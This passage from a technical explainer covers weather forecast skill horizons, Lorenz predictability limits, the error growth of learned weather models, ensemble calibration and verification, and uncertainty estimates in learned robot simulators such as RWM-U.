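The reported horizon for values at one moment and one grid point is 16 to 23 days, although individual results range from 15.5 to 28 days. Forecasts of averages over time or over large areas usually stayed skillful for longer. In the table below, > means that the forecasts still had skill when they ended.

| Quantity | One moment, 170 km detail | 8-day average, 170 km detail | 8-day average, 3,000 km detail |
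|---|---|---|---|
| West–east wind 1.5 km up, southern hemisphere | 15.5 days | 20 | 21.5 |
| Temperature 1.5 km up, southern hemisphere | 16.5 | 25 | >28 |
| Temperature 1.5 km up, northern hemisphere | 23 | >28 | >28 |
| Temperature 12 km up, tropics | 19.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

Each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the forecast horizon. Part of that gain is trivial, because an eight-day average centred on day 20 includes days 16 to 19, which are easier to forecast. Buizza and Leutbecher found that this did not explain all of the gain.

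The horizon also depended on choices unrelated to the weather, such as bias correction. Before scoring each forecast, the researchers subtracted the model's typical error for that place, season and lead time, estimated from 500 forecasts of past dates. Without this step, the horizon for tropical temperature 1.5 km up fell from 22 days to 12.5, and the horizon for its eight-day average fell from over 28 days to 6.5. Averaging shortened the uncorrected forecast's horizon, presumably because it smooths out random errors and natural variation but leaves a constant bias unchanged.

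The measured horizon also depended on the number of forecasts. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which is commonly used to map the flow about 5.5 km up, the northern horizon was 21 or 22 days with all 107 forecasts but 18.5 days with a subset of 28 spread over the year. With fewer forecasts, a small advantage is harder to tell from luck.

How long a forecast stays ahead also depends on the reference it is compared with. In the southern hemisphere, a single forecast of the same quantity beat one randomly chosen past year until day 21.5, while the ensemble beat the full set of past years only until day 19. The single forecast stayed ahead longer only because its reference was weaker. ECMWF sometimes uses a stronger reference than climatology. A chart in its *Newsletter #187* scores its physics ensemble against forecasts from ERA5, the system it uses to reconstruct past weather,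 with a bell-shaped margin of error added to those forecasts.

A skill horizon depends on the quantity being forecast, the scale and the reference forecast, so a model has no single horizon. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) puts ECMWF's horizons at under ten days for very detailed forecasts and up to a year for monthly sea temperatures in parts of the tropical Pacific. Similarly, a robot simulator might still predict whether the robot is upright long after it can no longer predict where each foot is. A horizon is also a generous standard, because skill just before it is barely above zero, which the paper accepts is too little for most users to do anything with.

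### Why there is a limit at all

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that even in a system of three simple equations, two runs that start almost identically can end up completely different. This makes forecasting hard, but it does not set a final limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach. If errors double every day whatever their size, halving the starting error always extends the forecast by a day.

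Lorenz found a more serious obstacle in 1969. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the small ones grow faster. Suppose that an error needs a time $T$ to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half their size, and that with each further halving the step takes only $r$ times as long. An error that starts in arbitrarily small eddies then reaches the largest systems after

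$$T(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

With $T = 5$ days and $r = 0.63$, the sum is 13.5 days. Better measurements can remove the errors at larger scales, but each improvement gains less time than the one before, and together they never gain more than 13.5 days. If $r = 1$, the sum has no limit and better measurements always help.

The value of $r$ depends on how the wind's energy is divided among scales. If the energy falls as $k^{-p}$, where $k$ is the number of waves that fit around the globe, a standard estimate of how long an eddy takes to turn over gives $r = 2^{(p-3)/2}$. For large weather systems $p$ is about 3, so $r$ is about 1. Below about 400 km $p$ is closer to 5/3, which makes $r$ about 0.63, so the smaller motions set the limit. Lorenz's much simplified two-dimensional model gave a limit of 16.8 days in one configuration.

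Such a limit would apply even to a perfect model. Real forecasts also suffer from errors in the starting state and in the model, and separating these causes takes different experiments. Bias correction raised the tropical horizon from 12.5 to 22 days. The atmosphere was the same in both cases, so the model clearly set the 12.5-day limit. To look for the atmosphere's own limit, Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), started several copies of the German physics-based model ICON from slightly different states on one date in June 2021 and timed how long they took to drift apart. They repeated this with smaller and smaller differences, down to a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty.

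At first, each reduction in starting uncertainty added a steady amount of time. Below about a tenth of today's uncertainty the gains shrank, and the total levelled off at 12 to 13 days. This is consistent with the 16 to 23 days above, because Selz and Craig measured the time until the differences reached a quarter of their maximum, whereas Buizza and Leutbecher counted any detectable skill. Selz and Craig's result also suggests that forecasts could still improve a good deal, because today's starting errors are about ten times too large for Lorenz's obstacle to dominate.

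### Learned weather models

Some of the best weather forecasts now come from learned simulators, which are trained on past weather and contain no agent. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these models, including Google DeepMind's GenCast. GenCast predicts 12 hours at a time, so a 15-day forecast has a depth of 30 predictions. It generates a plausible next state from the previous two states and random noise, and different noise produces different ensemble members. AIFS ENS, ECMWF's learned ensemble, predicts six hours at a time and needs 60 predictions for the same 15 days.

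ECMWF has run AIFS ENS, a learned ensemble, alongside its physics ensemble since 1 July 2025. ECMWF's *Newsletter #184* reports that AIFS ENS beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, despite its coarser grid (31 km against 9 km). However, *Newsletter #185* reports that its temperature forecasts were worse high in the atmosphere. At short lead times, AIFS ENS could also look worse than the physics ensemble when ECMWF scored both against its own analyses, which are estimates of the current weather that combine observations with the physics model. This disadvantage disappeared when ECMWF scored them against weather stations and balloons.

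Version 2 took over on 12 May 2026 and, according to ECMWF, produces 51 forecasts, each covering 15 days, four times a day. Most of the horizons Buizza and Leutbecher found are longer than 15 days, so lower errors within that period do not show that the horizon has moved. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), announced on 4 December, is an experimental learned system that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The 2015 results suggest that any skill at that range is likely to be in averages over long periods and large areas.

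### Learned models and tiny errors

Learned models forecast well, but they don't respond to very small errors the way physics-based models do. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) first showed this in a single learned model, Pangu-Weather. When the model was given almost identical starting states, the differences grew slowly from the start, as if the weather had no final limit of predictability. When the starting states differed by as much as today's measurement errors, it behaved much like a physics-based model.

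Selz and Craig's 2026 study covered six learned models. In the most detailed ICON runs, which resolve individual storm clouds, the variance between nearly identical forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora had no such burst of early growth. GraphCast and GenCast, both from Google DeepMind, had some fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise in the computation and was unrelated to rain. In two other models, the burst disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. The noise also gave some of the models a spurious forecast limit of 15 to 17 days. After about two days, differences between forecasts grew at roughly the same rate in all the learned models as in ICON.

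Chen and colleagues found that differences of ordinary size in learned ensembles grew realistically in large weather systems. At scales of about 400 km, NeuralGCM's differences started more than ten times too weak and failed to grow. The other three models' differences started at full strength at that scale, so this test, which used a single starting date, couldn't show whether they would have grown properly.

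Selz and Craig blame the training data, which are analyses of past weather with errors a thousand times larger than the differences in their test. A network can therefore be well trained without responding to such differences. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but for leaving out small and fast motions. They trained networks on output from a simplified climate model and from the Lorenz 96 equations, which has no measurement errors, and the burst was still missing.

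Lorenz 96 is a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but its error growth rate was about eight times too low. A network with the same design that was given the full data had a realistic error growth rate, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the first network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without carrying their errors along. If they are right, the low growth rate is part of the reason learned models forecast so well.

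Hassanzadeh and colleagues' evidence from a real weather model is weaker. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the time step shortened, the growth of small errors became more like that in physics-based models, but the useful range fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. A forecast counts as useful here if its departures from normal have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. Ordinary compounding of errors could explain much of the drop, because the 1-hour network makes 48 predictions in two days, while the 24-hour network makes only nine in nine days. The 1-hour network also produced more small-scale variation than its training data contain, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat as a warning sign.

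### Thirty days of skill, with hindsight

Others doubt that the missing burst is a fault. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, asked whether any starting state would let GraphCast follow the real weather for longer. For a date in 2020, they ran the forecast, measured its error against the weather that followed, and traced that error back through the network to find how to adjust the starting state. They repeated this many times. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in an analysis.

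Over 732 starting dates, this cut the squared error at day 10 by 86% on average, and reduced it on every date. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim optimised over 32 days. These runs stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and kept some significant correlation with the real weather until day 33. They infer that the large-scale atmosphere is probably at least this predictable. If so, errors in small motions may have only a weak effect on large ones, and a model without the burst isn't necessarily deficient.

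These were not forecasts, because the method uses the very weather it is meant to predict, and Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time. The results could also have another explanation. A storm in the second week might deflect the flow in a way that no measurement on day 0 could have revealed, and the optimiser can build that deflection into the starting state because it uses the later weather. Some evidence suggests that the adjustments also compensate for GraphCast's own faults. At day 4 they reduced GraphCast's error by 62%, but when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21%.

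Memorising can't fully explain the result, because the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce. The average adjustment also makes physical sense, because it strengthens a tropical circulation that ERA5 is known to underestimate. Still, the experiment shows only that a learned model can stay close to the real weather for a month, not that anyone could have predicted that weather. Selz and Craig mention this work as an alternative view and continue to trust physics-based models on the limits of prediction.

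### Why slow error growth can mislead

Timing how fast two nearly identical model runs separate gives an estimate of the horizon without any observations. This is attractive where real outcomes are scarce, but it measures only the model. The network trained on slow variables had a growth rate eight times too low, so by the horizon law its estimated horizon is eight times too long. Its forecasts were better than those of its more realistic counterpart, but the test would have given the same result if they had been very poor.

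The error matters most when someone extrapolates. Suppose a weather service wants to know how much further ahead it could forecast if it measured today's weather a thousand times more accurately. In a learned model where errors double daily whatever their size, that improvement would add about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement would add ten more. If the physics-based models are right, better measurements would not deliver most of those extra days.

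For everyday forecasts the missing burst seems to do no harm, because today's starting errors are large enough to outweigh it. Selz and Craig suspect it could matter in rare situations such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent, where small motions disturb large ones unusually fast. Robots face similar situations, such as the start of a fall. If a simulator has learned to smooth small differences away, its rollouts from slightly different states will look alike even then, and a tester could easily mistake their agreement for a sign that the robot is safe.

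## Does disagreement within an ensemble reveal how wrong a forecast is?

Agreement between rollouts can mislead, but testers would still like to use disagreement as a warning because they can measure it before the outcome is known. Weather forecasters have used it this way since the end of 1992, when ECMWF and its American counterpart began issuing ensemble forecasts (Buizza, 2018, *Introduction to the special issue on "25 years of ensemble forecasting"*). They have had decades to compare the disagreement with the errors that followed.

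### How forecasters build an ensemble

A weather forecast can go wrong because its starting state is inaccurate or because the model is, so forecasters vary both.

Purely random changes to the starting state are a poor choice, because many of them hardly grow. ECMWF therefore calculated the changes that its model would amplify most over a short period, which was two days in the version that Leutbecher (2010) describes in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*. The American centre added a small random change to the starting state, ran the model for up to a day, shrank the resulting difference to the size of a typical error in the estimated starting state, added it to the next starting state, and repeated. After several rounds, mostly growing changes were left. The Canadian centre imitated the source of the errors by estimating the current weather several times, with different random errors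 added to the observations. ECMWF later adopted a similar method, and *IFS Documentation* (2026) shows that its starting states still come partly from such estimates.

To represent errors in the model, some centres give each member a different model, or the same model with different settings. Others add randomness while the model runs. In 2010, ECMWF multiplied the calculated effects of processes too small for its grid, such as those in clouds, by $1 + r$, where $r$ is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.5 that changes gradually over about 500 km and six hours. *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP* (Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement planned for November 2024, which applies the randomness inside those calculations. Of the seven global ensembles that Buizza lists for June 2018, two did not represent model error at all.

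ECMWF also sized the changes to the starting states so that the ensemble's spread (the standard deviation of its members) matched its error on average over many cases. An average match in such a system therefore comes partly from tuning.

### What the spread should equal

An ensemble is calibrated if the real weather behaves like one more member. Suppose that on a given day, the $M$ members and the real weather are independent draws from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The real weather misses the centre of that distribution by $\sigma^2$ on average, in squared terms, and the mean of the $M$ members misses it by $\sigma^2/M$. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is the sum of the two:

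$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

The value of $\sigma^2$ differs from day to day, but averaging over many days gives

$$\text{mean squared error of the ensemble mean} = \frac{M+1}{M} \times \text{mean ensemble variance}$$

where each variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by $M-1$. The factor is 1.02 for 50 members and 1.2 for five. Nothing in the argument depends on lead time, so the relation should hold on day 1, when both sides are small, and on day 20, when both are close to the natural variance of the weather. Leutbecher and Palmer (2007), in *Ensemble Forecasting*, give the full derivation.

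Too little spread does the most harm to forecasts of rare events. The table compares a calibrated 50-member ensemble with one whose spread is half its typical error, assuming all distributions are bell curves.

| How often the real value lies | Calibrated | Spread half the error |
|---|---|---|
| within one spread of the ensemble mean | 68% | 38% |
| within two spreads | 95% | 68% |
| outside all 50 members | 4% | about 27% |
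| more than three spreads above the mean | 0.13% | 6.7% |

If the ensemble's spread is half as wide as it should be, an event that happens about one time in 15 appears to happen one time in 740. A tester worried about a cup slipping past 10 mm usually needs the probability in this last row.

Leutbecher and Palmer report that the three major global ensembles of the time had too little spread after about five days, possibly because they did not represent the growth of model errors well enough. Smoothing alone can also reduce spread. Hacker and Baumhefner, in *Flow-Dependent Calibration of Ensemble Spread Using Forecast Spectra*, show that if a model damps motions of some size to a fraction $R$ of their proper strength, the ensemble variance at that size falls to $R^2$ of its proper value, so $R = 0.7$ removes about half the variance. Spread can also be too large. ECMWF's *Upgrade to IFS Cycle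 50r1* lists a change made to reduce excessive spread in winds 10 metres above the ground.

### Why a match on average is not enough

Suppose that half of all days are calm, with a typical error of 1 °C, and half are stormy, with a typical error of 3 °C. The mean squared error is 5, so an ensemble with a variance of 5 every day passes the test above (ignoring the small correction for $M$). But its spread of 2.2 °C is too large on calm days and too small on stormy ones, and because it never changes, it doesn't indicate which days are stormy. A forecaster could get the same error estimate without an ensemble by attaching the root-mean-square error of past forecasts to a single forecast.

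A useful ensemble has more spread when the forecast is less certain. On 26 August 2005, three days before Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans, ECMWF's midnight ensemble gave widely scattered tracks. Twelve hours later the next ensemble's tracks were much closer together, and the hurricane followed a path near the middle of them.

A single hurricane could be a coincidence, so Leutbecher and Palmer tested whether spread predicts error across 89 forecasts from early 2006. They compared spread and error at 2,160 grid points, sorted the 192,240 pairs by spread, and divided them into 20 equal groups. At lead times of two, five and ten days, groups with more spread had larger errors. At five and ten days, the size of the errors matched the spread fairly well. At two days, the spread varied more than the errors did, with errors smaller than the spread in high-spread groups and larger than the spread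 in low-spread groups.

Part of this success came from geography. Some places always have more changeable weather than others, and a forecaster doesn't need an ensemble to know that. At day 5, the typical error in the group with the most spread was about 4.5 times that in the group with the least. When Leutbecher and Palmer divided each location's values by its usual spread, the ratio fell to about 2.7. The remaining difference reflects how the expected error changes from day to day.

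Forecasts have to be sorted into groups because a single day's error is weak evidence of whether that day's spread was right. Even when forecasts are perfectly reliable, errors vary considerably at any given spread (Van Schaeybroeck, 2015, *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*). In the example with calm and stormy days, an ideal ensemble would have a spread of 1 °C on calm days and 3 °C on stormy ones. The correlation between its spread and the size of its error would still be only about 0.5, because a stormy day's forecast sometimes turns out almost exactly right. A low correlation over single days therefore doesn't prove that an ensemble is bad.

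### Rank histograms and corrections

Another common check is the rank histogram. The forecaster sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the real value falls among them. Four members leave five possible places, and if the real value behaves like another member, each place should come up 20% of the time. With too little spread, the real value falls outside the members' range too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. Too much spread gives a hump in the middle, and a slope means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

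A flat chart can be misleading, too. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, work out what the comparison of spread and error really measures. Let $\sigma_x^2$ be the variance of one member's forecasts over all dates, $\sigma_y^2$ the variance of the real weather, $C_{xx}$ the covariance between two members, and $C_{xy}$ the covariance between a member and the real weather. For forecasts that are right on average, the expected gap between the two sides of the spread-error relation is

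$$(\sigma_x^2 - \sigma_y^2) - 2\,(C_{xx} - C_{xy})$$

An ensemble can pass the test if the two brackets cancel, even though calibration requires both to be zero. In one of the paper's artificial examples, the forecasts have four times the variance of the weather, with $\sigma_x^2 = 4$, $\sigma_y^2 = 1$, $C_{xx} = 3.3$ and $C_{xy} = 1.8$. The gap is $3 - 2 \times 1.5 = 0$, and the rank histogram is flat. Yet the ensemble overshoots whenever it predicts something unusual, and the real value lies among its least extreme members.

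Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in Canada's 20-member ensemble. In its five-day temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States in summer, spread and error matched once the average bias was removed. The forecasts still predicted very hot days too often, because their temperatures varied too much.

Misreading the test can lead to the wrong correction. In another example, each member varies twice as much as the weather (in standard deviation), and all the correlations are 0.9. Their formulas give a spread of 0.63 and a typical error of 1.0, so the spread looks too small. The right correction is to halve every member's departure from normal, which reduces both the spread and the error to 0.32. Adding random noise to the members would also make the two match, but at 1.0. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking separately whether the forecasts have the right average, whether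 they vary as much as reality does, and whether members resemble each other more than they resemble reality.

Forecasters can apply such corrections after the model has run, which they call post-processing. One method replaces each member $x_i$ with

$$x_i^* = \alpha\,\bar{x} + \beta\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the ensemble mean's departure from normal, $\alpha$ adjusts its size, and $\beta$ adjusts the spread around it. Forecasters estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from past forecasts and the weather that followed. The gains can be large. In a comparison of winter temperature forecasts that Leutbecher reports, ECMWF's ensemble did as well after correction as a combination of the four best ensembles in the study, its own included. A developer whose simulator has few recorded outcomes to learn from can't expect the same.

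### Ensembles of learned simulators

Developers of learned simulators usually build an ensemble by training several networks rather than by changing the starting state. They want to distinguish situations where the simulator lacks training data from those where the world is random.

If the same raise sometimes makes a cup slip 1 mm and sometimes 3 mm, no amount of data will make the next slip predictable. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. If the simulator has never seen a wet cup, more data would help, and they call this epistemic uncertainty. When each network $i$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the combined prediction splits into two parts:

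$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{average of the } \sigma_i^2}_{\text{randomness}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of the } \mu_i}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose that five networks predict mean slips of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 mm, each with a variance of 1. The combined forecast then has a variance of 1 from randomness and 0.4 from disagreement. This split is only as accurate as the networks' own estimates, and disagreement captures only part of the uncertainty due to what the networks haven't learned.

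PETS, a method from 2018, made this design popular in reinforcement learning. It sends many simulated runs through an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a variance, and picks the actions that do best on average. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, applied ensembles to offline learning, where a policy has to be learned from recorded data without new trials. MOReL uses disagreement to mark states as unknown. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward:

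$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the ensemble's estimate of its uncertainty about what follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is a weight. If $u$ is never smaller than the real one-step error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalized score in the simulator can't exceed its real score. This guarantee depends on the size of $u$, so an estimate that only ranks states correctly by uncertainty is not enough.

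Other methods use uncertainty to decide when to stop a rollout. MACURA, the method of *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, ends each rollout when the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. But this can miss errors that build up slowly. With a threshold of 0.1, a rollout can make 50 predictions with a disagreement of 0.09 each, and these could add up to an error of 4.5. Infoprop, from 2025, tracks the accumulated uncertainty instead. It also tries to keep the model's own uncertainty out of the simulated states while preserving the environment's randomness, which lets it run longer rollouts. Both methods still depend on the networks disagreeing where their predictions are wrong.

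### How one ensemble's spread compared with its errors

RWM-U, a follow-up to the simulator for the four-legged ANYmal D, uses a penalty like MOPO's. Five small output networks, or heads, predict the robot's next state, and their disagreement reduces the reward. RWM-U's developers describe this disagreement as a measure of trust that closely follows the prediction error. Singh (2026) tested that claim in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, a companion to his audit, on both the published model and ensembles he trained himself.

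The disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over rollouts of up to 100 steps. This isn't comparable to the 0.5 in the weather example, because Singh's error is a total over 45 numbers, which averages out much of the luck, and because disagreement and error both tend to rise with depth. A step counter also rises with depth, so he tested whether disagreement added anything to it. Disagreement ranked errors better than the counter at every depth from eight steps on. Among points at the same depth, after accounting for differences between rollouts, its correlation with error was still 0.42.

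The disagreement was far too small for the size of the errors. In a calibrated ensemble, 68% of outcomes lie within one predicted standard deviation. In RWM-U, only 16% did after one step and 4.6% after 100. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps. The spread may be even less accurate at long horizons than these figures suggest, because the published model may have trained on the test recordings. In Singh's own models, testing on training data made the spread look better at 100 steps.

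Singh found three reasons why the ensemble's spread understated its error. One is present before errors can accumulate, since the squared error after a single step was already 174 times what the spread implied.

The second cause is that the five heads share 89% of their parameters, so their forecasts can differ only in how each head uses the shared part's output. Ensembles of five fully separate networks were about twice as well calibrated at 100 steps.

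The last cause is how the published code runs the rollout. After each step, it averages the five predictions and feeds the average back to all the heads. The heads therefore start every step from the same state, so their disagreement at step 100 reflects only one step of divergence. In a weather ensemble, each member continues from its own previous state. When Singh ran RWM-U's heads separately, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. On a logarithmic scale, this closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error.

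| Ensemble | Squared error after one step, relative to what the spread implies (calibrated: 1) | Outcomes within one standard deviation at 100 steps, members run separately (calibrated: 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| RWM-U as published | 174 | 33% |
| Singh's versions with a shared network | 7.6 | 46% |
| Singh's five separate networks | 2.6 | 60% |

The last two rows come from only four independent test runs. In a larger test with 20 runs and three separate networks instead of five, the share was 48%. Separate networks run separately are clearly better, but still overconfident.

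The other half of the uncertainty, each head's own estimate of the world's randomness, had collapsed almost to zero. Singh traced this to the training objective. The code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution, $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, and penalizes its squared distance from the true value $y$. The expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2\right] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

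This objective is smallest when $\sigma = 0$, however random the world is. The RWM-U paper had taken the small values as a sign that the robot's surroundings contain little randomness. On artificial data with known noise, the same objective gave estimates 22 times too small, while a standard likelihood objective gave estimates of about the right size. RWM-U's policy never used its noise estimates, so their collapse did no direct harm, but they would have misled anyone who relied on them.

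### Repairing the scale

The obvious fix is to multiply the ensemble's spread by a separate factor at each depth, similar to weather post-processing. Singh held out each of the ten recorded episodes in turn, fitted the multipliers on the other nine, and tested them on the one held out. At all six depths tested, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the 68% expected under a bell curve. But at 100 steps, only 84% of outcomes lay within two standard deviations instead of 95%, so outcomes outside that range were about three times as common as they should have been. Multiplying the spread can't fix this, because very large errors are more common than in a bell curve.

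The repair was also less dependable on new data. When Singh tested his own models on episodes that were not in their training data, the multipliers calibrated the spreads in only 72 of 180 individual checks. The pooled results looked much better, at 67% within one standard deviation at 100 steps, presumably because spreads that were too wide in some episodes offset spreads that were too narrow in others.

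No single $\lambda$ in a penalty like MOPO's can correct for a spread that is too small by a factor that grows from 6.6 to 31 during the rollout. Raising $\lambda$ would be enough only if that factor stayed constant. The penalty can also be too large. In a simulator that Singh trained on 6 million steps from a physics engine, the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end episodes immediately. Over 2,000 training updates, the simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to one.

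### Can uncertainty say when to stop?

Singh tested several signals that don't require knowing the real outcome, and none worked as an alarm for when to stop a rollout or restart it from a true state. Such an alarm would be an attractive use of a good ranking.

He first tried to detect the step at which the simulator becomes worse than a forecast of no change. The score for this test is the chance that a signal is higher at a randomly chosen bad step than at a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Checking whether the predicted joint angles and speeds were consistent scored 0.54. The step-by-step growth rate of small differences scored 0.50. Counting steps scored 0.64.

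In a second experiment, the simulator could restart from the recorded true state a limited number of times per rollout. Singh compared restarts triggered by a signal with the same number of restarts at fixed intervals. Restarts triggered by the consistency check led to about 10% more error at 368 steps than the fixed schedule. Neither calibrated ensemble disagreement nor an average of the two signals beat the fixed schedule.

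This result contradicts the 0.90 correlation less than it seems to, because much of that correlation comes from distinguishing early steps from late ones, which a schedule also does. To beat the schedule, a signal has to find the right moment within a single rollout, and few moments may stand out when a robot trots steadily on flat ground. A signal might be more useful when a robot steps onto ice, but the recordings contain no such event, so the experiment can't test this. Even so, a developer who wants to limit rollouts by uncertainty should at least compare the method with a fixed limit.

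### Uncertainty in video simulators

Many video simulators start from random noise, so a tester can generate ten videos from the same image and actions and see how much they differ. Because all ten come from one network, their differences show how random that network has learned the world to be. If it was trained only on successful grasps, all ten videos may show a success. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks would better indicate what the simulator hasn't learned, but training that many models of this size takes a lot of compute.

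Another option is to train the video model to estimate its own errors. C3, a method from December 2025, estimates confidence for each small patch of the generated image and shows the estimates as a heat map. It is trained with strictly proper scores, which are best on average when the stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. In tests on two large collections of robot recordings, the estimates were well calibrated for scenes like those in training and helped detect unfamiliar ones.

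A map of uncertain patches can't be read directly as a probability of failure. A large area of background can be uncertain without affecting the task, while a few pixels between the gripper and the cup may determine whether the cup falls. Confidence in each image also doesn't show how errors accumulate once the policy acts on the generated images. A tester would have to recalibrate the estimates at the forecast length used in the test, as Singh did, and against outcomes such as dropped cups.

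### Members that are wrong together

Even Singh's separate networks were overconfident, which is not surprising, because they had the same design and learned from the same recordings. Suppose that each member's error consists of a part that all members share, with variance $B$, and a part of its own, with variance $V$. The members' disagreement depends only on $V$, but the squared error of their average is

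$$B + \frac{V}{M}$$

With $V = 1$, $B = 9$ and five members, the spread is 1 and the typical error is about 3. Both stay about the same with a thousand members. The extra members make the average more precise but not more accurate, and their agreement does not reveal $B$.

Shared training data can make $B$ large where failures occur. Singh trained single-network simulators on recordings that contain no falls. Given the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. Several such simulators would mostly have agreed that the robot would stay up. The published five-headed model, trained on different and far more extensive data, predicted none of the eight such falls of a policy trained inside it.

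Disagreement is therefore stronger evidence that a forecast is unreliable than agreement is that it is reliable. If five simulators each predict a different outcome for a cup, at least four are wrong, so the tester has something to investigate. If all five predict that the gripper will hold the cup, it may be because their training data contained no falling cups. Members trained on different data or built on different principles would share fewer mistakes, which is one reason weather centres combine different models. But comparing members cannot measure an error they all share. Finding that error requires a record of what really happened.

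## How do weather centres check their forecasts, rare events included?

Weather centres routinely score their forecasts, a practice they call verification. A centre archives each forecast when it issues it, so nobody can quietly drop a bad one. Once the forecast date arrives, the centre scores the forecast at every lead time. Centres compare rival systems on the same dates, because a model tested in a calm month could otherwise beat a better one tested in a stormy month.

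The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, sets standard procedures so that centres can compare results. *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, 2024) describes those for ensembles. Each global centre calculates its ensemble's spread, the error of the ensemble mean, and the CRPS (the score for probability forecasts introduced earlier) for a fixed list of variables. The centres exchange the results regularly, and a lead centre displays them side by side.

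ECMWF also tracks its long-term progress with eight headline scores, four of them for its ensemble. Two of the four give the lead time at which skill over climatology falls to a set level, 25% for the height of the 500 hPa surface and 10% for daily rainfall. Both are stricter than the skill horizon, where skill reaches zero. The third is the share of temperature forecasts with a CRPS above 5 °C, which is used because a good average can hide a few very bad forecasts. The fourth covers warnings of extreme wind in Europe.

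Scores in days make progress easy to see. In slides from 2017, Buizza and Leutbecher reported that the ensemble had gained 1.5 days over the previous ten years for temperature 1.5 km up and 1.7 days for rainfall, both in the northern hemisphere. Learned models have since brought further gains. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's learned ensemble, WeatherNext 2, had a CRPS 25% lower than that of ECMWF's physics ensemble.

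### What to score against

Most scores compare a forecast with the centre's own analysis for that date, which covers the whole globe. But the analysis comes partly from a model, and Richardson points out that an error shared by the forecast and the analysis will not show up in the score. If a model makes valleys too warm at night, and few stations report from those valleys, the forecast and the analysis will both be too warm there and the forecast will score well.

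Weather stations and balloons provide a more independent check, but their readings cover a much smaller area than the forecast values they are compared with. A model with a 20 km grid predicts the average rainfall over 400 square kilometres, while a gauge measures it at one point. A thunderstorm can fill the gauge and leave most of the square dry. Even a perfect forecast of the average would then score badly against the gauge, and an ensemble would seem to have too little spread.

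The choice of reference data can decide which model scores best. Many learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, so scoring them against ERA5 gives them an advantage. ECMWF's operational analyses slightly favour its physics model instead, as Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) rescored forecasts for 2020 in *Beyond the record* and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking. It is therefore reassuring that Wessel and colleagues confirmed their results with station observations.

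### Reforecasts

A year of archived forecasts contains few rare events, and ECMWF changes its model about once a year, so older forecasts come from older models. The centre therefore produces reforecasts, in which it starts today's model from reconstructed weather conditions from past dates and scores the results against what happened next. The bias correction that lengthened the tropical skill horizon relied on reforecasts.

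Reforecasts can also show when to trust a model. ECMWF has issued monthly forecasts only since 2002, but the slides by Buizza and Leutbecher include results for 45 starting dates between 1989 and 2008. These reforecasts predicted whether the third week ahead would be unusually warm. In the northern hemisphere, they had a little skill (0.04) when the Madden–Julian oscillation, a large, slow-moving pulse of tropical rain, was active at the start, and negative skill (−0.06) when it was not. Forecasters can use this result because they know the state of the oscillation on the day of the forecast.

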